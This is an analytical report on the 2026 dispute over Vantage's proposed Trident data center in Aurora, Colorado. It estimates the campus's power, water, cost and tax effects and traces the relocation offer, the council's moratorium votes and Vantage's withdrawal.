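QTS's campus at 1160 Gun Club Road gives an idea of how much electricity Trident might have used. Sentinel Colorado puts the QTS campus's capacity at 160 megawatts, and QTS expects its Colorado data centers to draw up to 200 megawatts within five years. The Center Square describes a campus of more than 177 megawatts that is almost certainly the same one, although the article doesn't name the operator and puts the site at 80 acres, while Axios puts it at 65.

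The rough estimate of Trident's power demand depends on which acreage is used for the QTS campus. At 65 acres, the QTS campus would have about 2.7 megawatts an acre, and Trident would need nearly 300 megawatts at the same density. If the QTS campus is 80 acres, the estimate for Trident falls to 240 megawatts. An Xcel representative said the largest single demand in Colorado is the EVRAZ steel mill in Pueblo, at up to 240 megawatts, which Trident would match or exceed under either estimate.

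If the campus ran constantly at 200 megawatts, a midrange figure, it would use as much electricity as about 210,000 average Colorado households, based on the Federation of American Scientists' conversion. Few campuses run at full power all the time. According to the memo, Colorado had no operating data center of 100 megawatts or more as of June 2026, so 160 megawatts is probably the most QTS's campus could draw, and its actual use is probably lower.

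Moving the campus within Xcel's territory would not reduce this demand, so Xcel would need the same power plants to supply it. A new site could change where the local power lines and substation go, which would matter to people living near them. It might also need a longer connection.

### Water

During the summer, residents' most common objection was about water. Timothy Elkins, a resident, asked Denver 7 why the city would plan another data center during a drought.

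The campus's water use would depend mostly on its cooling system. The Federation of American Scientists cites an industry average of 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 200-megawatt campus running constantly would consume about 2.3 million gallons a day, or more than 830 million gallons a year. CoreSite's 60-megawatt DE3 data center in Denver has a higher reported maximum rate of about 2.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 805,000 gallons a day.

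Aurora's nine existing data centers use an average of around 500,000 gallons of water a month each, according to Aurora Water, the city's utility, and together account for 0.3 percent of annual demand. By those figures, the city uses about 18 billion gallons a year. A 200-megawatt campus using water at the industry average would add about 4.6 percent to that, roughly 15 times what the nine data centers use combined.

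Closed-loop cooling almost eliminates this use. QTS's two Aurora data centers continually reuse the 300,000 gallons in their cooling systems. A 200-megawatt campus using water at the industry average rate would consume that much in a little over three hours. The Center Square estimates that a large data center like the one under construction in Aurora uses 1 million to 5 million gallons a day, based on a figure from a Florida association of water plant operators. If that campus is QTS's, the estimate is far too high, because it assumes evaporative cooling.

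Trident probably could not have relied on evaporative cooling anyway. Before the council took up its ban on the practice, Marshall Brown, who runs Aurora Water, said the city's existing standards effectively prohibited data centers that depended heavily on it. Jeffrey McFarland's worry that a closed system could leak is reasonable, but losing all of QTS's 300,000 gallons would amount to less than a third of an average golf course's daily water use, by the city's figures.

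Closed-loop cooling saves water but often uses more electricity, because it needs more fans and refrigeration. Sentinel Colorado summarized Grassmick's explanation as "Water and power usage is a trade-off." Engineers measure the extra load with power usage effectiveness, the total power a site uses divided by the power its servers use. For illustration, suppose the servers need 150 megawatts and closed-loop cooling raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1.3. The campus would then draw another 15 megawatts, as much as about 16,000 Colorado households. Generating that power would also use some water elsewhere, because coal and gas plants generally evaporate water to make electricity. The extra fans also add noise, so the system that best protects the city's water may make distance from homes more important.

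Most of the water Aurora's data centers use goes to landscaping, so Wiles wanted to drop the city's landscaping requirements. But both resolutions before the council in August called for landscaped buffers around data centers. A wide buffer of irrigated grass would increase water use, but the city could avoid this by requiring native plants.

Moving the campus to another site in Aurora would have had almost no effect on its water use. Aurora Water would still have supplied it, and the amount would still have depended on the cooling system and landscaping. If the campus had moved outside the city, another supplier might have had to provide the same amount of water during the same drought.

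### Who pays for the power

Many residents feared higher electricity bills. Harford (2026), in *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*, quoted Nathan Steele of Xcel as saying, "Data centers pay their own way." A few weeks earlier, a Denver7 viewer named Tony had demanded that they do so, in almost the same words.

At Wiles's town hall, Xcel representative Hollie Velasquez Horvath said data centers pay for their own distribution systems and any transmission lines they need. Xcel then owns the lines, while the data centers remain responsible for maintenance costs. If Xcel applies this policy fully, other customers should not have to pay for the wires that connect a campus like Trident.

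But besides the wires, Xcel may need new power plants, batteries and upgrades to shared parts of the grid. Whether other customers gain or lose depends on how much of these costs the data center's bills cover. Suppose serving a new campus costs an extra $100 million a year. If the campus pays $110 million, the surplus can help cover the cost of the existing grid and lower everyone else's bills. If it pays $90 million, other customers must make up the difference. They could also have to pay for a new power plant if the data center closes early or never uses the power it asked for.

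Utilities can guard against this with long contracts, minimum monthly payments and deposits. Xcel's public statements to Aurora residents did not describe such terms, so they do not prove the claim. Xcel also attributed its recent requests for higher rates partly to rising demand for electricity, "even excluding data centers." Because growing demand can raise rates, there is reason to check how Xcel would recover the cost of serving a 200-megawatt customer.

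There is little independent evidence on costs to customers. The Federation of American Scientists warns that utilities can pass on the cost of new transmission and generation to consumers, but does not estimate the effect on Xcel's Colorado customers. In a statement published by NRDC, an environmental group, Megan Kemp of the law organization Earthjustice said that large data centers were causing harm around the country where "meaningful community and ratepayer protections" were missing. Both organizations were campaigning for stronger rules, and Xcel has an interest in selling more electricity. HB-1030, one of the two data center bills that failed in 2026, would have required developers to invest in modernizing the grid before receiving tax incentives.

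The best test of Steele's claim about rates would be Xcel's filings with the state Public Utilities Commission, which must approve any rate change. The useful filings would show what it costs to serve large customers, how much their contracts guarantee they will pay, and how Xcel divides the remaining cost among households and businesses. Without those figures, the claim remains unproven. Aurora's council could not settle the question, nor would moving Trident to another site on Xcel's grid.

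### Revenue and jobs

The strongest local argument for data centers was tax revenue. QTS paid $4.55 million in property taxes in 2026, some of it for public schools. A data center also needs few public services, since nobody lives there and it adds no students to local schools.

Batchelor's figure of more than $24 million in revenue from data centers is harder to interpret because the period it covers is unclear. If it were an annual total, it would be more than five times QTS's property tax bill, only part of which goes to the city. It more likely covers several years or includes large one-time payments of sales and use tax, which companies owe on servers and building materials.

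The tax break that Aurora gave QTS shows how large those payments can be. Sentinel Colorado, citing 9News, reported that the city agreed to refund 40 to 60 percent of the company's sales and use tax, up to about $19 million. QTS would reach that cap if it owed $32 million to $48 million in tax, and the city would keep roughly $13 million to $29 million. One campus could account for most of Batchelor's $24 million, depending on whether he counted the money before or after refunds. Harford reported that a proposed ban on such tax breaks was part of the debate in November.

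Estimates of future revenue also vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists expects 17 proposed data centers in Colorado to bring in $144 million over ten years, an average of about $850,000 a year for each. QTS pays more than five times that in property tax, so the estimate may leave out some local taxes or include many projects that are much smaller.

Jobs are a weaker argument once construction ends. The same 17 projects would create almost 29,000 construction jobs, about 1,700 each, but the memo estimates only 43 permanent jobs at a 100-megawatt data center. If jobs rose in proportion to power, a 200-megawatt Trident would have employed fewer than 90 people. The memo describes most of the permanent jobs as low-paid work like security and cleaning. McFarland told Denver 7 he was "hard pressed to find Aurorans who have a genuine stake to gain."

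Moving Trident to an industrial part of Aurora would have preserved most of these benefits. But Aurora spans three counties and several school districts, so a different district might have received the property tax. If Vantage had left the city but stayed on Xcel's grid, Aurora would have lost the revenue, and its residents would still have faced any increase in electricity rates.

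## The October offer and the mayor's refusal

In October 2026, Vantage proposed moving Trident away from homes, which would have eased the noise and exhaust that neighbors feared. Coffman, who was trying to get a moratorium through the council at the time, turned down the company's terms. The council rejected the moratorium within days.

### Coffman changes course

In August, Coffman cast the tie-breaking vote against a pause. On October 5, a week after residents protested at a council meeting, he said he would try to halt Trident "regardless of the litigation risk that the city may face," Harford reported.

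Harford's headline linked the announcement to the public backlash, which is the most obvious reason for the change. The slow work on the rules may also have contributed. Coffman had preferred Curtis Gardner's resolution in August because of its 30-day timeline. Eight weeks later the council still had not adopted the rules, so his main argument against a pause was no longer convincing. The debate had also moved from data centers in general to one project beside particular homes. It is unclear how much each factor mattered to him.

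The mayor's remark about litigation suggests he knew that Vantage could argue for a review under the old code. It also weakened the company's position in any later bargaining, because the benefit of a negotiated move to the city was avoiding a possible lawsuit, and he had already said publicly that he would accept that risk.

It is less clear how he meant to stop the project, because a moratorium might not have covered an application the city was already reviewing.

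### The cancelled special meeting

On October 15 Coffman called a special meeting to reconsider a moratorium, but he cancelled it four days later. He told Harford that an indefinite moratorium was unlikely to pass "without their votes," though it is unclear whose votes he meant.

This is surprising given the August result. If all ten members had voted as they did on the Wiles resolution, Coffman could have broken the 5–5 tie the other way and passed a moratorium. So either he had lost at least one of the August supporters, or the measure needed more than a simple majority.

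A supporter might have expected to miss the meeting, or disliked a pause with no end date. The second explanation is more plausible if the August proposal was for six months, as Denver7 reported, than if it was already indefinite, as Sentinel Colorado reported. Denver7 described the Wiles measure as an emergency resolution, and some cities require more than a simple majority to pass emergency laws. It is unclear whether Aurora had such a requirement here.

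Moratoriums elsewhere usually had an end date. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) gives examples ranging from 45 days in Monterey Park, California, to a year in Chatham County, North Carolina, and Meade County, Kentucky. Even AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, which advocates these pauses, calls them "time-bound" and recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to hear about the issue and take part. An end date lets a hesitant council member support a pause without seeming to support a ban, and the moratorium that Aurora's council eventually passed in November had one.

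### Vantage's offer

Harford reported Vantage's offer on Thursday, October 22, three days after Coffman cancelled the meeting. The story appeared before 6 a.m. and included Coffman's refusal, so the offer and the refusal probably both date from October 21 or earlier.

Several important terms remain unclear:

| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| What Vantage would do | Scout for sites farther from homes |
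| What the city would do | Hold off on both a moratorium and new regulations |
| Length of the delay | 90 days, to January 20, 2027 if counted from October 22 |
| The pending application | Unclear whether Vantage would freeze it, withdraw it or continue with it |
| Search area | Unclear, including whether Vantage would look outside Aurora |
| Minimum distance from homes | Unclear |
| Signer and recipient | Unclear |

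Mark Freeman spoke for Vantage about relocation in November, but it is unclear whether he had any part in making the offer. The Office of the Governor of Virginia lists him as the company's press contact in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Vantage Data Centers to Invest $2 Billion*.

In that announcement, Vantage planned about 929,000 square feet of buildings on 82 acres in Stafford County. At the same density, Trident's 860,000 square feet would need about 76 acres, about 30 percent less than the 108-acre lot in Windler. Vantage could therefore have considered smaller parcels, although a tighter layout would leave less room between the equipment and the property line. Aurora had thousands of acres of proposed industrial land, so enough power was probably harder to find than enough space.

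It is also unclear what would have happened to the 35 nearby acres that Baxtel lists as land for expansion. At the Stafford County density, that parcel could hold nearly 400,000 square feet, almost as much as one of Trident's two buildings. Residents would have had good reason to ask for a promise covering both pieces of land.

### Why Vantage might have wanted a deal

By the time the offer became public, Coffman had admitted that he lacked the votes for a moratorium. Vantage may have made the offer before it knew this. If not, it was asking the council to postpone a measure that already seemed unlikely to pass.

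The regulations were a more certain threat than a moratorium, because the council had voted in August to write them. So even if the company never expected a moratorium, the 90 days could have been useful as time to file for a new site under the old code.

Vantage also had commercial reasons to avoid a long fight. Phoenix Business Journal's *Data center developers overhaul strategies as community backlash stalls Arizona projects* (2026) cites a report by JLL, a real estate services company, which found that winning over local communities had become the industry's biggest challenge. Only about 1 percent of the country's data center space was vacant, for the third year in a row, so a developer could expect to lease a finished building quickly and would lose rent for every month of delay.

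Moving would have caused delays, but the company might still have finished sooner on a site that few people opposed. If it stayed in Windler, the council might take up an appeal against the project, which the mayor had publicly promised to stop.

These are inferences from Vantage's position. The company's explanation of why it needed the city to wait is unclear, and it may have had a simpler reason. A developer would struggle to choose land sensibly without knowing whether the city will accept applications next month or how far from houses it must build.

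### Coffman's answer

Coffman told Harford that he did not support "any delays" to an indefinite moratorium or to the regulations, which he said would "ensure that we never have another Trident situation again."

The mayor said he refused because of future projects. Vantage was offering to solve a problem at one site, but he wanted rules that would prevent it throughout the city. From his point of view, the offer could have made a second Trident more likely, because a delay might have let Vantage file next to another neighborhood under the old code.

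He may have had other reasons for refusing. He had just reversed his August position, and residents might have seen a deal with Vantage as another reversal. He had also spent two weeks trying to win votes for a moratorium, and accepting a delay would have meant giving up that effort. There is no evidence that either reason was decisive.

Coffman was speaking for himself, and there is no sign that the council ever voted on the offer. Vantage needed the council to do nothing for 90 days, which did not strictly require the mayor's agreement. He could make the council act only by winning over enough members or breaking a tie.

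The council would have had trouble making a firm promise anyway. Elected bodies generally cannot sign away their power to pass laws, so a majority that agreed in October to wait could have changed its mind in November. Vantage's promise to search would have been just as hard to enforce unless the company accepted specific duties in a signed agreement. Each side would have had to trust the other, and only a few weeks earlier the mayor had dismissed the risk of a lawsuit between them.

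It is unclear how Gardner responded or whether other members commented on the offer. He had opposed a moratorium in August, so he had no obvious objection to postponing one, but he had reason to object to delaying the regulations, which came from his own resolution and were already late. Four other members had voted the same way as Gardner on both August resolutions. Vantage was therefore asking some of the members most likely to help it on the moratorium to delay the rules they had chosen instead.

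### The vote of October 26

The council voted down the moratorium on Monday, October 26. Residents shouted "shame." One of them, Gary Zimmerman, told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," and his neighbors cheered, according to Harford.

The vote count, the members' individual votes and the reasons they gave are unclear. Sentinel Colorado filed the story under the names of Coffman and seven members: the five who had opposed the Wiles resolution in August, and Alison Coombs and Gianina Horton, who had supported it. The list doesn't show how anyone voted. If all five August opponents voted no again, they still needed another no vote, an abstention or an absence to defeat a moratorium that Coffman supported, unless it required more than a simple majority.

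We can only guess why members voted no. Opponents of a pause had worried in August about driving away business, and they may have repeated that argument. The threat of a lawsuit could have been another reason. Vantage's offer might even have lost Coffman a vote, since a member who wanted the company to move could have seen a moratorium as the end of the negotiations.

It is also unclear why Coffman's proposal went to a vote a week after he said it would probably fail. He may have hoped a crowded room would change someone's mind. A recorded vote also forces each member to take a position that residents can remember at the next election.

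Residents' views of the offer are less clear than their views of the moratorium. The people who cheered Zimmerman wanted the council to act at once, so they probably opposed waiting 90 days. Residents who weren't at the meeting may have felt differently. Many of the objections to Trident were about its location, and a family living next to the site might have accepted a long delay in the city's rules if it got the campus moved.

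Vantage had asked the city to put off a moratorium for 90 days in return for a search. The council delayed it for part of that time without getting any promise from the company. When the council passed a moratorium on November 23, it had been 32 days since the news of the offer, more than a third of the time Vantage had requested.

### What each side stood to gain or lose

Except for Coffman's statement, the gains and losses below are inferences from the two sides' positions. These inferences assume that Vantage would have kept its application open during the search, which was its safest option if the terms allowed it.

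| Outcome | Residents and the city | Vantage |
|---|---|---|
| The city accepts and Vantage finds a site | The campus leaves Windler, but other developers have 90 days to file under the old code | It may file for the new site under the old code and face less opposition, but must pay for new land and a new power connection |
| The city accepts and Vantage finds nothing | Trident stays, and the city has lost 90 days | It has spent money on the search but keeps its place under the old code |
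| The city refuses and Vantage moves anyway | The campus leaves Windler, and new rules can apply wherever it goes in Aurora | It escapes the dispute but may face a moratorium or stricter rules |
| The city refuses and Vantage stays | New rules cover later projects but probably not Trident, and a lawsuit is possible | It keeps its filing date but must get past a hostile mayor and angry neighbors |

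If the search had failed, most of the harm would have fallen on the city. Vantage would still have had its application intact, perhaps three months further through the city's review. The offer therefore gave the company little extra reason to search hard. Its incentive had to come from its trouble in Windler, which existed whether or not the city agreed to wait.

To decide whether the deal was worthwhile, the city had to judge how much the delay would raise the chance that Vantage would move. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance was 40 percent without a deal and 60 percent with one. The city would then be giving up 90 days for an increase of 20 percentage points, not for the full 60 percent, because Vantage might have moved anyway.

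Nobody outside Vantage could have known those chances in October. The company left about a month later without getting its delay, which suggests that its chance of moving without a deal was higher than it may have looked. But one outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was, and the political pressure on Vantage had also changed by then.

### The case for accepting

The best reason to accept was that the council had few other ways to get Trident moved. Because Trident's application was already filed, residents could have won every vote they sought and still ended up with the campus next door. Vantage's offer at least addressed the campus's location, which was many neighbors' only objection.

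Vantage had offered only to look for another site. It could have reported in January that nothing suitable was available, and the city would have had no way to know whether the market was poor or the search was halfhearted. But no developer can honestly promise a new site before it has looked for one, so the lack of a guarantee does not prove bad faith. The city could have asked for regular reports on the parcels Vantage had considered and why it had rejected them.

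A negotiated move would also have reduced the risk of a lawsuit. Even a win for Aurora could have taken years and cost a lot in legal fees, and a loss could have forced the city to review Trident under the old code anyway. Coffman had said he was prepared for this, but the council and the taxpayers would have shared the consequences. But the benefit depended on the search succeeding. If Vantage had stayed in Windler and the city had then blocked the project, nothing in the known terms would have stopped the company from suing after the 90 days.

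Ninety days was also short compared with the time other places took to write rules. Denver's pause was to last until May 21, 2027, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). Aurora had begun work on its own rules on August 10, so a vote on January 20 would have come 163 days later, less than the 180-day minimum that the AI Now Institute recommends.

That comparison makes the offer look better than it was, because Denver had stopped taking new data center projects while it wrote its rules. Developers there could not use the time to get projects in before the rules took effect. Developers in Aurora could have, and Vantage was asking the city not to change that.

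Waiting might still have done little harm. City staff could have kept drafting during the search if Vantage objected only to a final vote. By early December the council was planning its last vote on the 750-foot setback for about December 22, so waiting until January 20 would have delayed that rule by about four weeks. The moratorium would have been delayed by about eight weeks. Council members did not have these dates in October, but they knew the regulations were running late.

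### The case for refusing

During a delay, any developer could have filed an application and kept the old rules. Microsoft's application shows the danger was real. The company filed in October, as The Denver Focal reported, and went ahead with its data center after the moratorium passed.

Microsoft filed anyway, so its case is not evidence that Coffman's refusal protected the city, though it is unclear whether the company filed before or after October 22. A refusal could keep developers out only if the council then passed a measure to do so, and it did not pass a moratorium for another month. Still, if the city had publicly promised to wait until January, every other developer would have known how long they had to file.

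The open application was another reason for caution. If the city had approved Trident's site plan during the search, Vantage could have gained vested rights at the site it was offering to leave. The company would then have had less reason to move and could have asked for more in return.

The city had some control over the timing, but deliberately slowing the review during a truce would have given Vantage a grievance and perhaps another argument in court. A written agreement to suspend the review would have been safer for both sides.

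As far as is publicly known, Vantage had also not said how far the new site would be from homes. Moving from 500 feet away to 1,000, for example, would count as "farther" but would reduce the noise by only about 6 decibels. The old code might have let the company build next to a different subdivision, whose residents had no part in the negotiations. Coffman's answer makes most sense as a response to this risk, because only a general rule would have protected people who did not yet know they might end up living near a data center.

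He could also have worried about setting a precedent, since other developers might try to postpone new laws by choosing an unpopular site and then offering to leave it. This objection is weaker, because few companies would spend money on land and a site plan just to gain 90 days, and the city could have refused the next request.

Two weeks after the offer, Freeman told Harford that "no decision has been made to relocate the project." The statement fits a sincere offer as well as it fits the conclusion opponents could draw from it, that Vantage had never committed to leaving. Vantage had asked for a delay in return for searching for other land, the mayor had refused, and the company owed the city nothing. Announcing a move before it had found that land would also have let sellers raise their prices.

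### Possible compromises

There is no sign that either side proposed a compromise in October. Coffman rejected the delay outright, and it is unclear whether Vantage then offered other terms. Several arrangements could have met at least some of the objections.

Vantage could have withdrawn its application first and then searched for another site. That would have removed the threat to Windler immediately and proved that the company was serious. But Vantage would have lost its protection under the old code and, if the search failed, would have had to start again under rules it had not seen. The company would have been very unlikely to agree to this without a firm promise from the council, and the council could not easily make one.

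A conditional withdrawal would have divided the risk more evenly. Vantage could have signed a commitment to withdraw from Windler as soon as the city accepted a complete application for another site, and suspended its Windler review until then. If it found no other site, it could have resumed the review. The suspension would have delayed the project by at most 90 days, and Vantage did not plan to open the data center until 2028. Even a short delay could have mattered, though, if Vantage had already promised a tenant a completion date.

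The council could also have passed its rules at once but delayed when they took effect. Vantage would then have known the required setback before it bought any land, which would have given it the certainty it needed to choose a site. But the delay would also have given every developer with a nearly finished plan a reason to apply before the rules took effect, and the city might have received more applications than if it had said nothing.

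Exempting only a relocated Trident from a moratorium would have avoided that problem, and the council could have required Vantage to file within 90 days and give up the land in Windler. Other developers might have complained of special treatment, and the city would have needed to justify the exemption by pointing to the application Vantage was giving up. The arrangement would also have needed votes Coffman did not have, though the exemption might have won over a member who opposed a moratorium because of the legal risk.

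Coffman had good reason to refuse the offer in the form that became public, but less reason not to make a counteroffer. One that froze the application and set a minimum distance would have tested Vantage's intentions within days, and the city could have kept working on its regulations while it waited for a reply. The council later considered a rule on relocating Trident, but Sentinel Colorado did not report that it was up for a vote until November 18, nearly four weeks after the news of Coffman's refusal.

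## The November rules and Vantage's withdrawal

On November 6, eleven days after the council voted down a moratorium in front of angry residents, Harford reported that Coffman was seeking another vote amid calls for new regulations and a ban on tax breaks for data centers. Sentinel Colorado filed the story under the mayor's name and those of Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson, the five members who had opposed a pause in August. It is unclear who was calling for these measures, but those five had already preferred rules to a pause once, and a tax measure would have let them act on data centers again without agreeing to a pause.

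Vantage gave no public sign of leaving. Mark Freeman, the company's press contact, said Vantage had made no decision to relocate Trident.

### The ban on tax breaks

The council probably voted on the evening of November 9, since Harford's next report appeared before dawn on Tuesday, November 10. The ban on tax incentives advanced and the moratorium failed. Neither vote count is known.

Alison Coombs, who had supported a pause in August, said the council already had "the ability to vote on every sales and use tax incentive" that came before it. If so, the ban added little, because members could already refuse a tax break they disliked. But with a ban, developers know before they choose land that Aurora will not offer them a refund, though a later council could repeal the ban.

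Losing a tax break would probably not have stopped Trident. Aurora agreed to refund QTS up to about $19 million in sales and use tax for a 160-megawatt campus. At the same rate per megawatt, a 200-megawatt Trident would have received about $24 million. If Trident had cost as much per megawatt as Vantage's Nevada campus, it would have cost about $2.7 billion to build, and losing the refund would have added less than 1 percent. It is also unclear whether Vantage had asked for a refund.

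### The Trident relocation rule

By November 18, two more measures were waiting for a vote: another moratorium and what Sentinel Colorado called a "Trident relocation rule." The rule's wording and sponsor are unclear, as is whether the council passed it.

The only clue to the rule's content is that the newspaper filed the story under Powhaton Road, a north–south road in eastern Aurora, beyond E-470. The rule may have let Vantage apply for a site near that road despite the moratorium, or it may have required data centers to be east of the road. The road may also have come up in the story for some other reason.

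An exemption for Vantage is the most likely of these, though this is a guess based on a headline and a keyword. It would explain why the rule named a single project and came up alongside a moratorium. Without an exemption, a moratorium would have kept Vantage from applying anywhere else in Aurora, giving the company a reason to keep its application in Windler. A rule setting a geographic boundary would more likely have had a general name, and it could not easily have forced Trident to move, because state law protected the pending application from most new rules.

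### Whether Vantage left before the vote

The council passed the moratorium on Monday, November 23, and Vantage had probably given up the site by then. Harford's story on the vote, published at about 7:30 that evening, quoted Mayor Coffman as saying, "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed." He was presumably speaking to the residents who had fought Trident. Vantage had already applied, so a pause on new applications would not have ended their fight. The remark makes most sense if Coffman knew that the company was leaving. Members of Join Unite, the residents' group, also remembered learning of Vantage's decision before the council voted.

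The exact date of the decision is unclear. Sentinel Colorado was still quoting Freeman's denial on November 18, which would put the decision in the five days before the vote. But the quotation matched the one from November 6 word for word, so the newspaper may have been repeating an old statement, and Vantage could have decided earlier in the month.

The council passed the moratorium after Vantage decided to withdraw, so the moratorium cannot have caused that decision, although the prospect of one could have. Vantage's decision may also have helped the moratorium pass. The same council had rejected a moratorium two weeks earlier. Once Vantage was leaving, members who feared a lawsuit from the company had much less to worry about, and any who had wanted to keep negotiations going no longer needed to. The moratorium's end date may have helped too, since Coffman had called for an indefinite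 one in October.

### What the council had approved by early December

The moratorium lasts through September 2027, or 311 days if it runs to the end of that month. That is more than three times the delay Vantage requested. It also outlasts Denver's pause by about four months, so a developer could apply in Denver again while Aurora's moratorium is still in effect.

On December 1 Harford described both the moratorium and the regulations as new, but the council had not yet voted on one of those regulations, the setback from homes. It advanced that rule a week later and planned a final vote two weeks after that. If the ban on tax incentives followed the same schedule from November 9, its final vote would have fallen on November 23, the night of the moratorium. Harford might therefore have been referring to that ban.

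| Provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Length of the moratorium | November 23, 2026 through September 2027 |
| Exemptions from the moratorium | Microsoft's pending project continued; any written exemptions, including one for a relocated Trident, are unclear |
| Setback | At least 750 feet between large data centers and residentially zoned land; advanced, with a final vote due in late December |
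| Cooling | The council had ordered a ban on evaporative cooling in August; unclear whether it had passed |
| Noise | Existing limits for each zone; no new limit known |
| Size classes | The setback applies to "large" data centers; the threshold is unclear |
| Tax breaks | A ban had advanced by November 10; final vote unclear |
| Vote counts | Unanimous for the first vote on the setback; unclear for the moratorium and the tax-break ban |

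The unanimous vote on the setback shows how far the council had moved. Around the end of the summer, Amy Wiles told The Center Square that she supported larger setbacks and public reporting of energy and water use, but added, "I don't believe that will happen." The members she expected to favor business voted with her on setbacks, but there is no sign that the council had taken up public reporting by early December.

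Limiting the setback to large data centers follows Coffman's earlier argument that standards should vary by size. The limit exempts small server halls but gives developers a reason to design buildings just under the threshold. A developer could also try to split a campus into smaller projects unless the rule counts them together.

A complete cooling ban would rule out recycled water as well as drinking water, although using recycled water would put less strain on the city's drinking supply. A reader commenting under Sentinel Colorado's report on the August votes pointed to Aurora's Sand Creek plant, which can recycle 5 million gallons a day for parks and golf courses. At the industry's average rate, a 200-megawatt campus with evaporative cooling would need nearly half of that. It is unclear whether the council considered an exception for recycled water.

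### How the rules would have affected Trident

Trident's application was already on file, so most of the new rules probably would not have applied to it. They would have mattered if Vantage had filed a new application for the same land, and they still matter to anyone who buys the land.

Of the known rules, only the setback could have changed the site plan much. Suppose the 108-acre lot is a square, with sides of about 2,170 feet, and that residential zoning begins right at its edge. The land left for buildings would then depend on how many sides border homes:

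| Sides that border residential land | Land more than 750 feet from it |
|---|---|
| One | 71 acres |
| Two, meeting at a corner | 46 acres |
| Two, facing each other | 33 acres |
| Three | 22 acres |
| Four | 10 acres |

The two buildings would have covered about ten acres. With homes on one or two sides, Vantage could have kept both buildings by moving them away from the edge and using the buffer for roads, drainage and landscaping. With homes on three sides, it would have had trouble fitting the generators, cooling equipment and substation. With homes on all four sides, it could not have built the project as designed. These figures are illustrative because the shape of the lot and the zoning around it are unclear.

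The buffer's effect also depends heavily on how the city measures the distance. The table is based on measuring from the buildings. If the city measures from the edge of the data center's lot, a strip of residential zoning along the fence would rule out the site however Vantage arranged it. If it measures from the buildings but ignores outdoor equipment, a developer could put the generators, which are among the loudest equipment on the site, inside the buffer.

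The words "residentially zoned" could leave a gap in the rule. Aurora's Mixed-Use Airport district allows houses and apartments but isn't an ordinary residential zone. If the rule counts only residential districts, a data center could still be built close to homes in a mixed-use district. Large developments with their own planned zoning raise the same problem. The city could close the gap by measuring from any land where a master plan allows homes.

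A ban on evaporative cooling would probably have changed little, because Aurora Water's existing standards already ruled out relying heavily on it. The moratorium would have had more effect on Vantage's expansion plans. Baxtel lists the company's other 35 acres nearby as a "land bank," meaning land a developer holds for later use. As far as is known, Vantage had not applied to build there, so it would have had to wait until at least October 2027. The setback would also take a larger share of this smaller lot, leaving about 14 acres for buildings if the lot is a square with homes along one side.

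### Microsoft's project

Microsoft filed its application for a site near East 56th Avenue and E-470 in October, several weeks before the moratorium, so the project could go ahead under the old code.

On the night of the vote, northeast Aurora had two large data center proposals that residents knew about or would soon discover. The moratorium stopped neither, because Vantage was already giving up one and Microsoft had already filed the other. Its benefit is that it applies to projects nobody had yet submitted, including any new proposal for the land Vantage was leaving.

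The Wiles resolution of August 10 would have paused new applications while the city wrote its rules. Even a six-month pause would have lasted until February 2027, so Microsoft could not have filed in October unless the council had ended it early. Coffman's tie-breaking vote in August therefore helped Microsoft more than anything he refused in October hurt it. It is less clear whether the resolution would have affected Trident, because the date of Vantage's application is not known.

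If Microsoft has applied only for a first phase, the new rules may still apply to nearly three-quarters of its planned floor space. But by the time the moratorium ends, the first building could have its roads and power connection, and council members may find it harder to object to a second building next to it than to the first on open land.

### What Vantage gave up

Harford wrote that Vantage had "abandoned its proposed site," which is narrower than abandoning the project. Other accounts from the same week described the decision both as withdrawing the proposal and as agreeing to relocate it. It is unclear whether Vantage formally withdrew its application to the city, case DA-1707-46.

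Until Vantage withdraws the application, it could in principle change its mind and ask for a review under the old code. Once it withdraws, anyone who wants to build a data center there has to file a new application and meet the new rules. Neighbors would therefore have reason to ask the city for the status of the case, whatever the company has told reporters.

It is also unclear whether Vantage will sell the land, hold it or propose another use. The moratorium prevents a new data center application there until at least October 2027, but it does not change the zoning. A developer could still apply to build a warehouse or another business that the zoning allows, which would bring its own noise and traffic.

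There is no public confirmation that Vantage was still looking for a site in Aurora. If it was, it would have had to wait ten months to apply for another site there unless the relocation rule exempted it, leaving less time to open Trident in 2028 as planned. Without an exemption, the company would have had good reason to look in another city or county, perhaps still within Xcel's territory.

### Why Vantage left

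Public opposition is the best-supported explanation. Harford attributed the decision to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods, and Coffman told residents that they had won. Residents had applied pressure publicly for two months, from the September protest to the October meeting at which Harford described cries of "shame." Their pressure had also turned the mayor from an opponent of a pause into its main supporter.

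Both statements call for caution. A mayor has an obvious reason to credit voters with a victory. It is unclear whether Harford was relaying Vantage's own explanation, and even if so, a company benefits from saying that it listened to the neighbors, which may help it at the next site. That explanation also doesn't account for the timing, since residents were at least as angry in late October, when Vantage stayed.

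Expected rules are a weaker explanation for Vantage's withdrawal. The company had strong legal protection against them, and the council had rejected a moratorium on October 26 and November 9. A developer worried mainly about new rules would also have wanted to apply for its next site before a moratorium passed. Vantage appears to have given up its old site just before the vote, and as far as is known it had not applied for a new one. That makes more sense if the company expected an exemption or planned to leave Aurora than if the rules were driving its decision.

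Even without passing any rule, the council could still have taken up an appeal against Trident's site plan. That would have been risky for Vantage after the residents' anger on October 26.

Finding a better site may have made it possible for Vantage to give up Windler. According to Harford's October 22 headline, Vantage was scouting for a new site while it asked for the delay, so the search may have begun before Coffman refused. Four weeks later the council was considering a relocation rule, and Vantage gave up Windler within days. That sequence would fit if Vantage had found land, perhaps near Powhaton Road, and wanted permission to use it. But nobody has publicly identified a replacement site, and Freeman denied in November that Vantage had decided to move.

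Little evidence suggests that Vantage ran short of money. It had secured a $2 billion credit facility in September and reserved transformer capacity in October. Those deals made leaving easier, since the company could use the credit and the transformers elsewhere. A tenant could have pulled out or asked for a different location, but Trident's tenant, if it had one, is unknown.

The most plausible account combines two of these causes. Opposition made building at Windler slow and unpredictable, and the prospect of building elsewhere made leaving practical. Microsoft stayed despite opposition from some of the same residents, so opposition alone does not always drive a company out. However, Microsoft's project was newer to the neighbors, who had not yet had two months to organize against it.

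### Amazon in Northern Virginia

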